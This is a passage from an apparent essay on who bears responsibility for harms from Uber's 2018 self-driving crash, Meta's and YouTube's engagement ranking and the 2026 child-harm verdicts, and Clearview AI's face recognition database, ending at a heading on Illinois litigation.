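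Some of Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the official ones. He wrote that a car suffered damage "nearly every other day" in February 2018, or about 14 times that month. The NTSB found 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. The NTSB counted only cars that were driving themselves, so Miller may have included damage under manual control, or scrapes too minor to enter the company's records. His complaints about operators, though, fit well with what investigators later found.

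The email shows what several executives had been told before the crash, but not what they knew when they removed the second operator, because Miller sent it about five months after that decision. Uber had only five days before the crash to respond to a long list of complaints, but it could have taken some steps quickly. It halted all its public-road testing the day after Herzberg died, so it could also have paused on 14 March, or at least put two people in each car it kept on the road. Asked about the email, the company said it was committed to "key safety improvements" and had included Miller's information in an internal safety review.

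### Arizona's rules

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had opened the state's roads to self-driving cars by executive order in August 2015. Companies did not have to apply, and they could test a car with nobody in it as long as someone could direct its movement if necessary. The order also set up an oversight committee, which met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A representative told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without adding much safety. Neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies.

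Ducey issued a second order on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. It required written statements from companies that tested cars without anyone inside. It added no safety conditions for cars with an operator, so Uber had nothing to submit.

The NTSB said the Arizona Department of Transportation contributed to the crash, and criticised the state for still having no safety-focused approval process in November 2019. The department deserves only part of that criticism, because neither of Ducey's orders told it to require applications for tests like Uber's. Ducey could have added that requirement, and he was able to act quickly. Eight days after the crash, he ordered the department to suspend Uber's testing.

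The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets federal vehicle standards, also did not require companies to submit safety assessments. It invited them to do so but did not evaluate the assessments it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had sent one in, while California alone had granted 62 testing permits. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* quotes board member Jennifer Homendy as saying at the hearing, "In my opinion they've put technology advancement here before saving lives".

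### What needs correcting in the 2019 account

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article nine months before the Board finished its work. They wrote that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They added that the engineers felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

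Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not recognise that the car was about to hit something until 1.2 seconds before. By then, the car could not avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set. Volvo's system might well have prevented the crash, but it would have used its own radar and camera rather than Uber's early detection.

The description of the brake merges two decisions that Uber made for different reasons. Uber disabled Volvo's system because of the radar and braking conflicts. Separately, it added a one-second delay to its own software because it worried that false alarms would cause sudden, violent manoeuvres. The confusion is understandable because early official findings included only one explanation. Fortune (2019) quotes federal investigators saying that Uber had disabled automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

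Uber may have added the one-second delay partly out of fear of embarrassment, since a car that brakes for no reason looks bad. The NTSB did not report such a motive, though, and none of its 19 findings concerns the chief executive or pressure from rivals. Claims about their role still depend on journalists' reports from 2018. The closest support in the official record is Uber's statement that using one operator per car let it run more cars.

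The larger problem is that the article attributed the decisive choices to engineers and left out the organisation's role. The NTSB mainly criticised Uber as an organisation, which removed the second operator, seldom checked on the remaining one and had nobody with a background in safety management in charge of safety. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, said that the collision was "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. His vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call it an accident and described it as predictable and avoidable.

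None of this refutes the article's main point that incentives belong in the explanation, but it does weaken the picture of well-meaning engineers with little choice. That picture persisted after the investigation, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* later cited the crash as an example of a risk with structural causes.

### The moral crumple zone

The person in the driver's seat received the criminal punishment. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), took over the charging decision because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB issued its findings, she announced that her office had reviewed all the evidence and found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber.

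Polk sent Vasquez's case back to the police for further investigation. She doubted that the widely seen crash video showed the scene accurately, according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). In the video, Herzberg seems to step out of darkness about two seconds before impact. But when police drove the same car along the road at 5 mph at the same time of night, the driver spotted an officer in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. That made it much harder to argue that Vasquez could not have seen Herzberg.

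Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on fault in their claim.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having only limited control over it. The system and the company behind it receive less of the blame as a result.

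Vasquez does not fit the description perfectly. She had full authority to brake and enough time to do so, and she was breaking a rule she had been taught. Her conviction isn't unjust merely because others were also at fault. She could control her own attention that night, but she had no say in how her employer had set up the test. It had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and had taken away the colleague who might have kept her alert. It then relied on her as the last defence against software that could not reliably handle a pedestrian in the middle of the road.

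The law explains some of the imbalance. A prosecutor can point to one driver's use of a phone over a few seconds, whereas Uber's failings were spread over months and several managers. A suit for damages could not have used the NTSB's report to fill this gap, because US law bars it as evidence. Polk decided only whether to bring criminal charges, not whether Uber's managers behaved acceptably, and on the evidence they did not.

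### Whether competition forced the choice

The NTSB found in 2019 that all six companies testing self-driving cars in Pennsylvania kept two operators in each one. The state's guidance allowed a single operator, even at higher speeds if that person had enhanced training, so the companies could afford a second person while competing with one another. This is the best available comparison for Uber, and it weakens the argument Uber might make that any company facing the same competition would have taken the same shortcuts.

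This comparison doesn't show how many rivals used two operators in March 2018. Pennsylvania issued its guidance after the crash and partly because of it, and Herzberg's death may have made every company more careful. In late 2019, Sumwalt was still concerned about the safety culture of numerous other developers and prepared to tell senators so.

Uber had run its tests with two people per car until a few months before the crash, and it went back to two when testing resumed. It knew about the safer option, could legally use it, and could afford it, having already paid for it. Using one person per car let Uber put more cars on the road, which gave it a competitive advantage but was hardly necessary for its survival.

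The no-difference claim fails for Herzberg's death. She would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road or if Uber had found a way to keep Volvo's automatic braking on, and quite possibly if a second operator had been in the car. No rival was about to send another car down the same road at the same moment, so the people who made those choices cannot argue that someone else would have killed her anyway. A company might make that kind of argument when five competitors sell the same harmful product.

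The claim is more plausible for the overall danger of such tests, especially Arizona's part in it. In June 2019, 21 states still had no rules on testing self-driving cars. If Ducey had demanded a safety plan in 2015, Uber could have moved its tests, and the danger, to one of those states. California's 62 permits suggest that many companies would have accepted the paperwork, although the NTSB noted that nobody had yet studied whether state rules like California's made testing safer. A federal requirement would have left Uber no state to move to, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had chosen to keep its assessments voluntary.

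## Social media ranking: Meta, YouTube and the 2026 verdicts

The harms people attribute to social media are harder to trace to anyone's decision than Elaine Herzberg's death was, because they involve several competing companies and billions of users rather than one company's test on one road. Critics mainly accuse the companies of making politics angrier and injuring children. A former employee and several lawsuits have made internal documents public, so outsiders can now examine some of the choices behind both accusations.

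### How engagement ranking works

The simplest feed shows the newest posts first. The big platforms instead rank posts, largely by predicted engagement. For each post that might appear, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it or reshare it. The platform multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = (w_like × p_like) + (w_comment × p_comment) + (w_reshare × p_reshare)

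The post with the highest score comes first. Real systems predict many more actions, including how long someone will watch a video. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights.

Suppose a user could see either a friend's holiday photo or an angry post about politics. The probabilities here are invented.

| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score if every weight is 1 | Score if a like counts 1, a comment 30 and a reshare 5 |
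|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.215 | 0.525 |
| Angry post | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0.100 | 1.050 |

With equal weights, the photo comes first. With the second set, the angry post scores twice as high as the photo, even though the posts and the user's tastes are the same.

### The structural account

Platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers. Ranking posts by engagement keeps people on an app longer, and a company that shows them calmer posts may lose them to a rival. People often comment on what upsets them, so the ranking moves upsetting posts up, and people who write for an audience learn to produce more of them. On this account, harmful content spreads even though hardly anyone at the companies wants it to.

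*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what 806 Twitter users saw in the ranked feed with what they would have seen in a chronological one. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, so Twitter could not simply say it was giving people what they wanted.

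*Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), a statement by the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, describes design that captures young people's attention as "the business model working as intended". That may be true, but managers still decide how hard to pursue engagement, as Facebook's did in 2018.

### Facebook's change of January 2018

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", such as discussions between friends and relatives. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site.

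Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the internal history in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. They drew on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. Comments and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Under the new points system, a like earned 1 point, a reshare without text 5 and a significant comment 30.

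Facebook's researchers later warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new ranking had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change.

The pressure on that party was structural in the 2019 article's sense, because the party faced new incentives and responded sensibly to them. But those incentives came from a points system that one company had just rewritten and could rewrite again.

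Facebook's researchers proposed corrections, and Zuckerberg accepted some of them. They suggested removing the extra boost for posts that the system expected long chains of users to reshare. Early tests suggested that this reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for civic and health information in spring 2020. In April 2020 a manager proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend it to other subjects. She told colleagues in a note afterwards that he did not think the company could apply it broadly, and that he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions that the 2018 change was meant to increase. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

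Correcting Facebook's ranking did not always reduce use of the site. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, reported that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxicity. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

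These are journalists' accounts of selected documents, and the note on the April meeting gives one employee's understanding of what her chief executive had said. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Most of the known warnings came after January 2018, so the launch itself may have been an honest mistake. Even so, the documents show that by 2020 Facebook's leaders knew of the side effects and had a tested way to reduce at least one of them, so keeping the boost for most subjects was a choice to protect engagement. It has been much harder to establish that this choice made anyone more hostile to their political opponents.

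### What the feed experiments found

Academics working with Meta ran experiments around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users given a chronological feed for three months with users who kept the ranked one, among 23,391 participants on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy content. The researchers found no significant change in how polarised they were, either on the issues or in their feelings about the other party.

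Two companion experiments, each with about 23,000 Facebook users, each changed one part of the feed. Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts. Users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but were no less polarised. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

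These results count against the simple claim that the algorithm makes its users hate each other, but they don't rule out harm from the 2018 change. Participants had already spent years with ranked feeds, and Facebook was using emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that those measures made the ordinary feed look better than it normally was. The experiments also changed what individual users saw while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else's ranked feed. If the damage came mainly through people like the Polish campaigners, who adapted to the ranking weights, both groups in the experiment were exposed to it.

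Newer work on X, formerly Twitter, has found that changing the feed's ranking affects how people feel about the other party. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 participants install a browser extension, so they did not need the company's permission. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, people who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of it felt colder by a similar amount. The effect is small, and nobody knows whether it lasts or accumulates.

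Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned almost 5,000 US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the ranked feed shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but moving others off it did not shift their opinions back. Neither change affected how people felt about the opposing party. One likely reason for this difference between joining and leaving the ranked feed is that users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm, which would also help explain why switching off the ranking in 2020 had so little effect.

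Together, the experiments support the claim that a feed with more hostile posts can make people slightly more hostile in the short run. They do not show that Facebook's 2018 change polarised the United States. Facebook's decision to make the change is well documented, but the political harm people attribute to it remains unproven.

### Designing for children

The accusation about children concerns product design more than ranking weights, especially features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and filters that alter a person's face. Lawyers focus on these features partly because Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs argue that it does not cover how the companies built the product.

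Some of the trial evidence shows that Meta wanted to attract tweens. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes an internal document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Instagram's minimum age is 13, but according to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps.

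CNA's *Meta disregarded its own research on teen harm, Tennessee tells jury* reports that a lawyer for Tennessee showed jurors a 2017 document in which Meta product managers wrote that features such as notifications and infinite scroll "are inherently at odds with well-being". The managers said Meta needed to warn the public, and the lawyer said it never did. Meta's lawyer answered that such documents prove the company was looking for problems so that it could fix them. He has a point, since a company that never studied its effects on teenagers would have no embarrassing research, but his answer holds only where Meta acted on what it found.

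The clearest dispute about a single decision concerns filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*, plaintiffs alleged that Zuckerberg stepped in to stop a ban on these filters in 2020, although almost two dozen experts had favoured it. No court has ruled on that allegation. Meta agreed in 2026 to ban such filters for minors, so a ban was evidently feasible.

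### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as K.G.M., brought the first of the personal-injury cases to reach a jury. She started using YouTube at six and joined Instagram at about nine or at 11, depending on the report. She said compulsive use had led to depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

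On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta's share was $4.2 million. Unlike the degrees of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern calculate, a jury's percentages have to add up to 100, because they are used to divide the damages.

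The companies argued that Kaley's troubles had other causes. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media use as a factor. The companies also said there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. Google added that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media. Zuckerberg told the jury that people would not keep using a product that gave them a bad experience, which is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of addiction as continued use despite harm.

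The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, not whether the apps had created all of her problems. A harm can have more than one substantial factor, so the jury could accept everything the defence said about her home life and still find the companies liable.

One day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. It found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, including about sexual exploitation. The sum is the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. The law dates from 1970. Adjusted for inflation, the same penalty would be about $3 billion, according to WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling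 leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so legislators had let the deterrent shrink to about an eighth of its original value.

### Appeals, settlements and later trials

In June, the trial judge in Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed on 7 July, and YouTube said it would follow (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The companies have since avoided another verdict in a personal-injury case.

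| 2026 | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May | A Kentucky school district against Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok | All four companies settled |
| July | R.K.C., a Florida teenager, against the same four | Three settled. He dropped his case against Meta, which said it had paid nothing |
| August | Second phase of the New Mexico case, before a judge | Meta must pay $567 million more, for a total of $942 million, and change its platforms. It said it would appeal |
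| August | State attorneys general against Meta | Meta settled for up to about $17 billion without admitting wrongdoing |
| October and November | Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., against the same four companies | All four settled, Snap two days before opening statements |

R.K.C.'s lawyers said he dropped his case to avoid a gruelling trial, while Meta called the claims baseless (Duffy, 2026, *Florida teen drops addiction case against Meta ahead of second 'bellwether' trial*). Neither his withdrawal nor the settlements amount to a finding for either side. The settlements also kept evidence out of public view. Zuckerberg, the Instagram chief Adam Mosseri and Snap's chief executive Evan Spiegel had all expected to testify in the autumn trial (The Straits Times, 2026, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*), but after the settlements they no longer had to.

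The states' case had got further. In June the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss it, finding real disputes of fact over whether the platforms are addictive and whether Meta had falsely denied designing them that way. Meta had argued that its denials could not be false because "social media addiction" is not an established psychiatric condition, according to Reuters' *Meta loses bid to dismiss US states' lawsuit over child addiction claims*. The trial opened on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on child safety at Meta, testified that internal studies found far more harmful experiences among young users than the company publicly acknowledged. The states also accused Mosseri of promoting a "Take a Break" feature that few teenagers used, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta settled the next day, before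 the jury could decide whether the platforms are addictive. The deal also ended Tennessee's separate trial.

### How strong is the evidence of injury?

The Los Angeles verdict concerns one young woman and rests on the civil standard of proof, which is "more likely than not". It cannot establish how many other children the platforms have harmed. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) and concluded that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population.

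Experiments with adults have found small benefits from stopping social media use. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for one or six weeks before the 2020 election. The six-week group reported feeling slightly better than the one-week group, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Women under 25 seemed to account for most of the improvement on Instagram. The study included no children, and it tested whole platforms rather than single features such as infinite scroll.

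The average effect can be small even if a minority are seriously injured, so these findings don't contradict the jury's verdict. But they mean the case against the companies is stronger on their conduct than on the total harm. Misleading parents about known risks is wrong even if the average child is unaffected, and the New Mexico jury based its finding on that kind of conduct.

### Why Meta is liable and Zuckerberg is not

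Lawyers for young people also sued Zuckerberg himself. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* dealt with claims in 25 cases that he had fraudulently or negligently concealed the dangers. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in April 2024 that he had no duty to disclose safety information to users with whom he had no "special relationship", according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits* (2024). She let the plaintiffs argue instead that he was liable as an officer who had taken part in Meta's concealment, but she rejected that argument in November.

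Her reasoning shows how a company can be liable when the person who controls it is not. The law attributes to a company what its employees do in the course of their work, so plaintiffs can build a case against it from one team's warning, another team's feature and an executive's reassuring public statement. An officer is liable only for wrongful acts that he personally directed, authorised or joined in. The plaintiffs pointed to Zuckerberg's controlling stake, his influence over design decisions and the warnings he had received, but the judge wrote that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient." The wrong they alleged was concealment, and they could not identify an occasion on which he had ordered anyone to suppress information.

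This rule keeps executives from being held liable for everything their staff do, which seems fair in a firm with tens of thousands of employees. It also recreates the problem of many hands inside the company, because the more an executive delegates, the harder it is to show that he took part. Gonzalez Rogers ruled only on whether the complaints alleged enough against Zuckerberg, not on his conduct, and she remarked that later evidence might reveal a more active role.

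### Would restraint have sent children to a rival?

The 2020 experiments offer some direct evidence that platforms compete for attention. When Guess and colleagues gave Instagram users a less engaging feed, the users shifted some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. If Meta alone had made Instagram less engaging for teenagers, part of the benefit would have been lost in the same way.

The August settlement deals with this problem openly. Meta must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). About $5 billion of the money also depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable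 duties and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta's chief legal officer said the plan's success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead".

Yet Meta accepted the two-hour limit, the night block and the ban on surgery filters without waiting for anyone else. It made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, so it could have afforded these measures earlier. The no-difference claim is therefore plausible for the total time teenagers spend on their phones, but weak for specific features that Meta could change at little cost. It fails for Meta's misleading statements, because no rival could have made them for Meta.

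A law that binds every platform would remove the excuse of competition, and California had passed one restricting personalised feeds for minors. In November 2025 Meta sued on free-speech grounds to stop the state from enforcing those restrictions against it (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). Meta may be right about the constitution, but a company that says it cannot act safely unless its rivals do too is poorly placed to ask a court to block a rule that applies to all of them.

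## Loss of privacy: face recognition and personal data

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that AI may make personal data easier to collect, share and sell. Clearview AI, a small New York company, was already doing this with faces. It copied photographs from public websites, without asking the people in them, and built a search engine that could identify a stranger from one picture. Few people outside law enforcement knew about it until Kashmir Hill described it in the New York Times in January 2020. Google and Facebook had already built similar technology and chosen not to release it, so we can see what their refusal achieved.

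### How a face becomes searchable

Clearview first scrapes public pages, such as social media profiles and news sites, using automated programs that copy every picture containing a face, along with the page's address. According to Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), an algorithm then converts each face into a vector, a list of numbers that describe features such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the jaw. When a customer uploads a photo, the software converts that face in the same way and looks for similar stored vectors.

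A common measure of closeness is the straight-line distance between two vectors u and v:

d(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²]

Suppose a vector had only three numbers and the uploaded face was (0.2, 0.7, 0.4). A stored face at (0.3, 0.7, 0.4) is 0.1 away, and one at (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) is about 0.85 away. With a cut-off of 0.3, the software would report the first as a match and ignore the second. Real vectors are much longer. False matches become more numerous as the database grows, and Clearview had more than 60 billion images by May 2025. If its software wrongly accepted one comparison in a billion, a single search could return about 60 pictures of the wrong people.

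The photographs were public before Clearview copied them, but someone who saw a stranger in the street needed a name to find that person's pictures. Hamilton (2026), ruling for a US federal appeals court in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, noted that a search can now reveal who the stranger is and sometimes their relationships, politics and religion. This fits the 2019 prediction closely. Software made billions of old pictures commercially valuable, which gave companies a reason to collect them.

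### Who built Clearview and who bought access

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview. According to Biometric Update, the company depended on investors' capital and government contracts. *Your Face Is Not Your Own* (Hill, 2021) reported that the founders worried about how people would react to their product. So they at least expected objections, although that doesn't show they thought the product was wrong.

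Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. One early customer, the department store chain Macy's, became a defendant in the lawsuits that followed Hill's article. The people suing also alleged that Clearview had given access to political allies, including some members of Congress. According to Hamilton, Clearview's only customers since 2022 at the latest have been federal and state agencies and their contractors.

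Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview has 236 clients, 190 of which are police, federal investigative or military bodies. The Bureau of Indian Affairs has used Clearview, and Cushing and Masnick note on the website Techdirt that the US immigration enforcement agency ICE also pays for it.

These agencies also made decisions. Once Clearview stopped selling its database to private companies, it could continue only if public bodies kept buying. They had a serious reason to buy. The trial court in the American case noted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. But each agency still chose to use a database of photographs of people, none of whom had agreed to be included.

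### Google and Facebook held back

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said of face recognition at a conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* Earlier that month he had said that building a face database would be "crossing the creepy line", Spak (2011) reported in *Google: Facial Recognition Too Creepy for Us*. Hill later told Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous'*, that Schmidt had worried about what a dictator might do with the technology.

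Google turned down an early, fairly crude version of face search. According to the Star Tribune, Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota that the system had a 50% chance of identifying someone in a picture of a room if they faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online.

Facebook's engineers also built a tool they claimed could name any face, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which summarized New York Times reporting. At an internal meeting in 2021, the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called such a feature "hugely controversial" and said the public needed to debate it. Facebook shut down its existing face recognition system that year and deleted more than a billion faceprints, according to Digital Trends.

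Both companies had been involved in face recognition. Facebook paid $650 million and Google $100 million to settle claims under an Illinois law on biometric data. They had refused only to let the public identify strangers. They may also have been protecting themselves, because a large company has a reputation to lose and attracts lawsuits. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog said it had little trust in Schmidt's statements about privacy.

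Whatever their motives, these companies knew of the danger and did not need the product. Clearview's founders knew of similar objections, but they had more to lose by refusing because face search was their whole business. They had still chosen to start that business, which competition does not force anyone to do, even if it may push existing companies to match their rivals.

The founders may also have had a less intrusive product to sell, one that did not require copying everyone's pictures. When Clearview settled a lawsuit in 2022, Ton-That said it could offer commercial customers its algorithm without its database of scraped photographs (Clearview AI's own press release). A bank could use the algorithm alone to check that a customer matches the photo on an account. It would be much less useful to police who want to identify an unknown suspect, and there is no evidence that Clearview could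 have survived by selling only this.

The refusals by Google and Facebook did not keep face search off the market. If Clearview had also refused, others would still have sold it. Boykis pointed out in her newsletter that a Russian service was already matching strangers' photographs to social media profiles before Hill's article appeared. In 2017, two programmers in Poland founded PimEyes, a face search engine that anyone can use. It had only about 12 staff in 2023. Because a small team could build such a product, one company's refusal was unlikely to prevent it.

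The refusals probably reduced the harm. Google could have offered face search to its enormous number of users years before most people had heard of Clearview. Instead, face search spread through police departments and smaller websites. Invasions of privacy become more common when the tool is on everyone's phone, even if a determined stalker could already find a similar one elsewhere.

Hill's book *Your Face Belongs to Us*, in an extract published by Live Science, describes an earlier debate in which people disagreed about much of face recognition but agreed that nobody should release an app for identifying strangers. This informal rule influenced companies that cared about it, but it could not bind Clearview, an unknown newcomer that saw an opportunity in breaking it.

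It also might not last among the companies that had followed it. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), the New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned a feature called "Name Tag" for its smart glasses, and that Zuckerberg wanted it partly to make them stand out from other devices. In June WIRED found much of the necessary code in an app already on people's phones. Meta had never switched the feature on, and it would have searched only faces stored on the user's own device, far fewer than Clearview searches. Meta removed the code the day after WIRED's report, so publicity could still change its behaviour, at least for now.

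### European fines and the attempt to reach managers

After Hill's 2020 article, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Venmo sent letters demanding that Clearview stop scraping their sites. Its database still grew from over 20 billion images in 2022 to over 60 billion in 2025. European regulators had a stronger basis for objecting because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for handling personal data and gives biometric data special protection. They have fined Clearview a total of about €100 million since 2021, according to PPC Land.

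The Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million of this in September 2024 after finding that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data of people in the Netherlands (EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*). It also ordered Clearview to stop or face up to €5.1 million more in penalties. Clearview filed no objection and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The company told Tech Monitor that it did nothing that would bring it under the GDPR and that the decision was "unenforceable".

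So far Clearview has been right about enforcement. By October 2025 it had not paid its fines or stopped processing European data, though in Britain it was still appealing (CyberInsider). The Dutch authority also warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview would be illegal. This warning may have more effect than the fine, because the authority can enforce the law against those organisations.

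In the UK, the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled for Clearview, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025. Williams, Church and Butler (2025), in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, considered whether data protection law applied to an American company that scrapes the internet for faces. Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

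The Court of Appeal scheduled its hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. The law can cover a foreign company if it monitors the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview argues that its search engine does not do this, and that an order to delete data could end its business. Privacy International, a campaign group, replies that working for foreign police does not exempt a company from British law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

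The Dutch authority also said that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that directors are already liable if they know their company is breaking the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so, because they are then consciously accepting the violations (NL Times). This test is close to an ordinary judgement of blame, as it depends on what directors knew and could do. It is also broader than the American rule that kept Zuckerberg out of the social media cases, which requires evidence that he took part in the wrong. But the authority did not find anyone liable in this announcement.

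Austria's criminal law offers another way to hold managers responsible. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group led by Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could in principle face prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains that the GDPR lets member states punish some breaches as crimes, and that Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. The complaint asks prosecutors to act and is not itself a criminal charge.

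### Illinois and the American class action

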